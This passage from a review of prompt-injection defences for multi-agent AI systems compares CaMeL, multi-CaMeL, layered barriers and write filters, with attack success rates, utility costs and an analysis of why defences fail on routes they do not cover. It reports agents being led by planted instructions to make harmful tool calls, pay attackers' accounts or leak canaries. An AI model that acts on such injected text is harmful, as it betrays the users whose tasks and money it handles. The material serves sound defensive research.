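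A false account number is a different problem because the program takes an account number from the invoice and can receive the attacker's. Rules about data can stop the payment, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains for altered recipient addresses. In the invoice system, someone would have to write a rule that permits payments only to registered accounts.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that work with screenshots. The planner writes its whole program before any model reads the screen, and a separate multimodal model describes the screen and locates buttons. The software checks the second model's output and stops if it detects an attack. An instruction in a picture can therefore mislead the model that reads the screen, but cannot change the plan.

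#### From one agent to several

The protection can fail when one CaMeL agent puts untrusted text into a request to another, as in the earlier Slack example. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* proves that if a system has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will lead one agent to include that data in its instructions to another. The proof assumes only that the agents can pass results on in the usual ways.

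The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and values from tools. The next agent's planner can read the instruction, which is ordinary text, but can refer to the values only by name. The software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the invoice system, the payment agent's planner would receive "pay this supplier" and a name for the account number, but never the note's wording.

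The researchers split AgentDojo's tools among groups of agents and made 949 attack attempts for each model and setting.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the separate agents did so by passing from one agent's data into another's instructions. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without any defence, so they were too weak to show how well the designs would withstand a determined attacker. The case for multi-CaMeL therefore rests more on its design, which keeps the attacker's words away from every planner, than on these results. The tests also used no rules about data, so they don't show how well such rules would catch a false account number.

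These designs make agents less useful. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points. The losses were smaller for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, at 13.4 points with CaMeL and a further 0.85 with Multi-CaMeL. One reason for the loss is that the planner must write its program before the tools return any output, so developers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance.

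#### Several partial barriers

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* combines four weaker measures, which it tests in a system of six agents that analyse financial documents:

- **Signatures.** Each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it.
- **Filters.** A small classifier looks for instructions in whatever enters or leaves an agent.
- **Limited tools.** The software, not the prompt, determines which tools each agent can use.
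- **Monitoring.** A separate program looks for unusual patterns of messages between agents.

Together, the measures lowered the average success rate of 14 kinds of text attack from 31.2% to 4.2%, according to the paper. Averaging the paper's category figures in the same way as the starting rate gives 3.2%, so the exact result is uncertain. The measures added 225 milliseconds to a job that took 4.8 seconds, and the classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. The tests used fixed attack wordings and older models.

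Signatures alone would not stop a relay. If the first agent copies a planted sentence into its note, it still signs the note. The signature proves which agent wrote the note, but not that its contents are safe. The record of contributors could help if the payment agent used it to treat anything from an invoice as data rather than as instructions.

Other hand-offs can bypass a defence in the receiving model altogether. Baser and colleagues did this by giving a defended model the internal state of an undefended one.

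### When a defence guards the wrong entrance

A sound defence can fail because the attack takes a route it does not cover. Wang tested this in the canary study with three defences, separately and all together:

- **Spotlighting** puts markers around untrusted material so that the model can recognise it.
- **A query detector** uses another language model to check the agent's outgoing requests for signs of an attack.
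- **A write filter** searches for suspicious words in anything an agent is about to save to memory.

In the trials with text planted on web pages and in databases, every attack on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat v3 succeeded in all four conditions. There were eight runs for each combination of model and setting.

Wang attributes this to the defences not covering the routes the attacks took. The spotlighting defence marked documents, but the instruction arrived in a tool result. The query detector examined outgoing requests rather than the incoming material that contained the instruction. The write filter checked what agents saved, but in one type of attack the instruction was already in memory before the agent started.

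This explains the query detector's failure well, but the other two failures less well. According to the paper, spotlighting put its markers around tool results. If so, it did cover the route and failed for another reason. The attack with planted memories cannot explain why the write filter failed with web pages, because there the first agent had to save its summary before the second could read it.

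The write filter worked with PDFs. DeepSeek sent the canary in all six undefended runs with visible or white text, but in none of six runs with the filter. The query detector again made no difference. Each combination of model and PDF type had only a few runs, and a filter that searches for particular words may miss an instruction that is worded differently. The filter looks promising for this relay, but its failure with web pages remains unexplained.

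Monitoring the agents' behaviour gave little time to react. GPT-4o-mini typically made the harmful tool call one step after it read the injection, while some DeepSeek runs took up to 12 steps. Wang also measured how far each action departed from the user's original task. This measure rose clearly only when the agent made the harmful call, so it could help an investigator afterwards but not prevent the damage. The number of reports was a simpler sign of an attack, since attacked GPT-4o-mini agents sent more than twice as many as usual. Software that allowed only the one report the user requested could have blocked the second.

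The table compares the defences by route. "Adaptive attacks" means that someone searched for attacks against the defended system.

| Defence | Text layer | Page image | Relay | Measured cost | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictionary | Helps, but little on some models | No protection | Not tested | 26% to 55% higher price; up to 10 points fewer coding tasks solved | Yes |
| OCR with warnings | Not designed for it | Partial | Not tested | An extra model call for each image | No |
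| Gradient token masking | No protection | Perturbations only | No protection | 7% more time; needs the model's weights | No |
| Least privilege and confirmation | Limit the harm | Limit the harm | Limit the harm | Setup work and interruptions, not measured | No |
| CaMeL in each agent | Protects the plan | Protects the plan in the screenshot version | Can fail between agents | 22 points fewer tasks completed on average | No |
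| Multi-CaMeL | Protects the plan | Not tested | Protects the plan | 25 points fewer tasks completed on average | No |
| Four combined barriers | Partial | Not tested | Partial | 5% more time; 2.3% false alarms | No |
| Write filter | Only when an agent saves the text | Not tested | Worked with PDFs, failed with web pages | Not measured | No |
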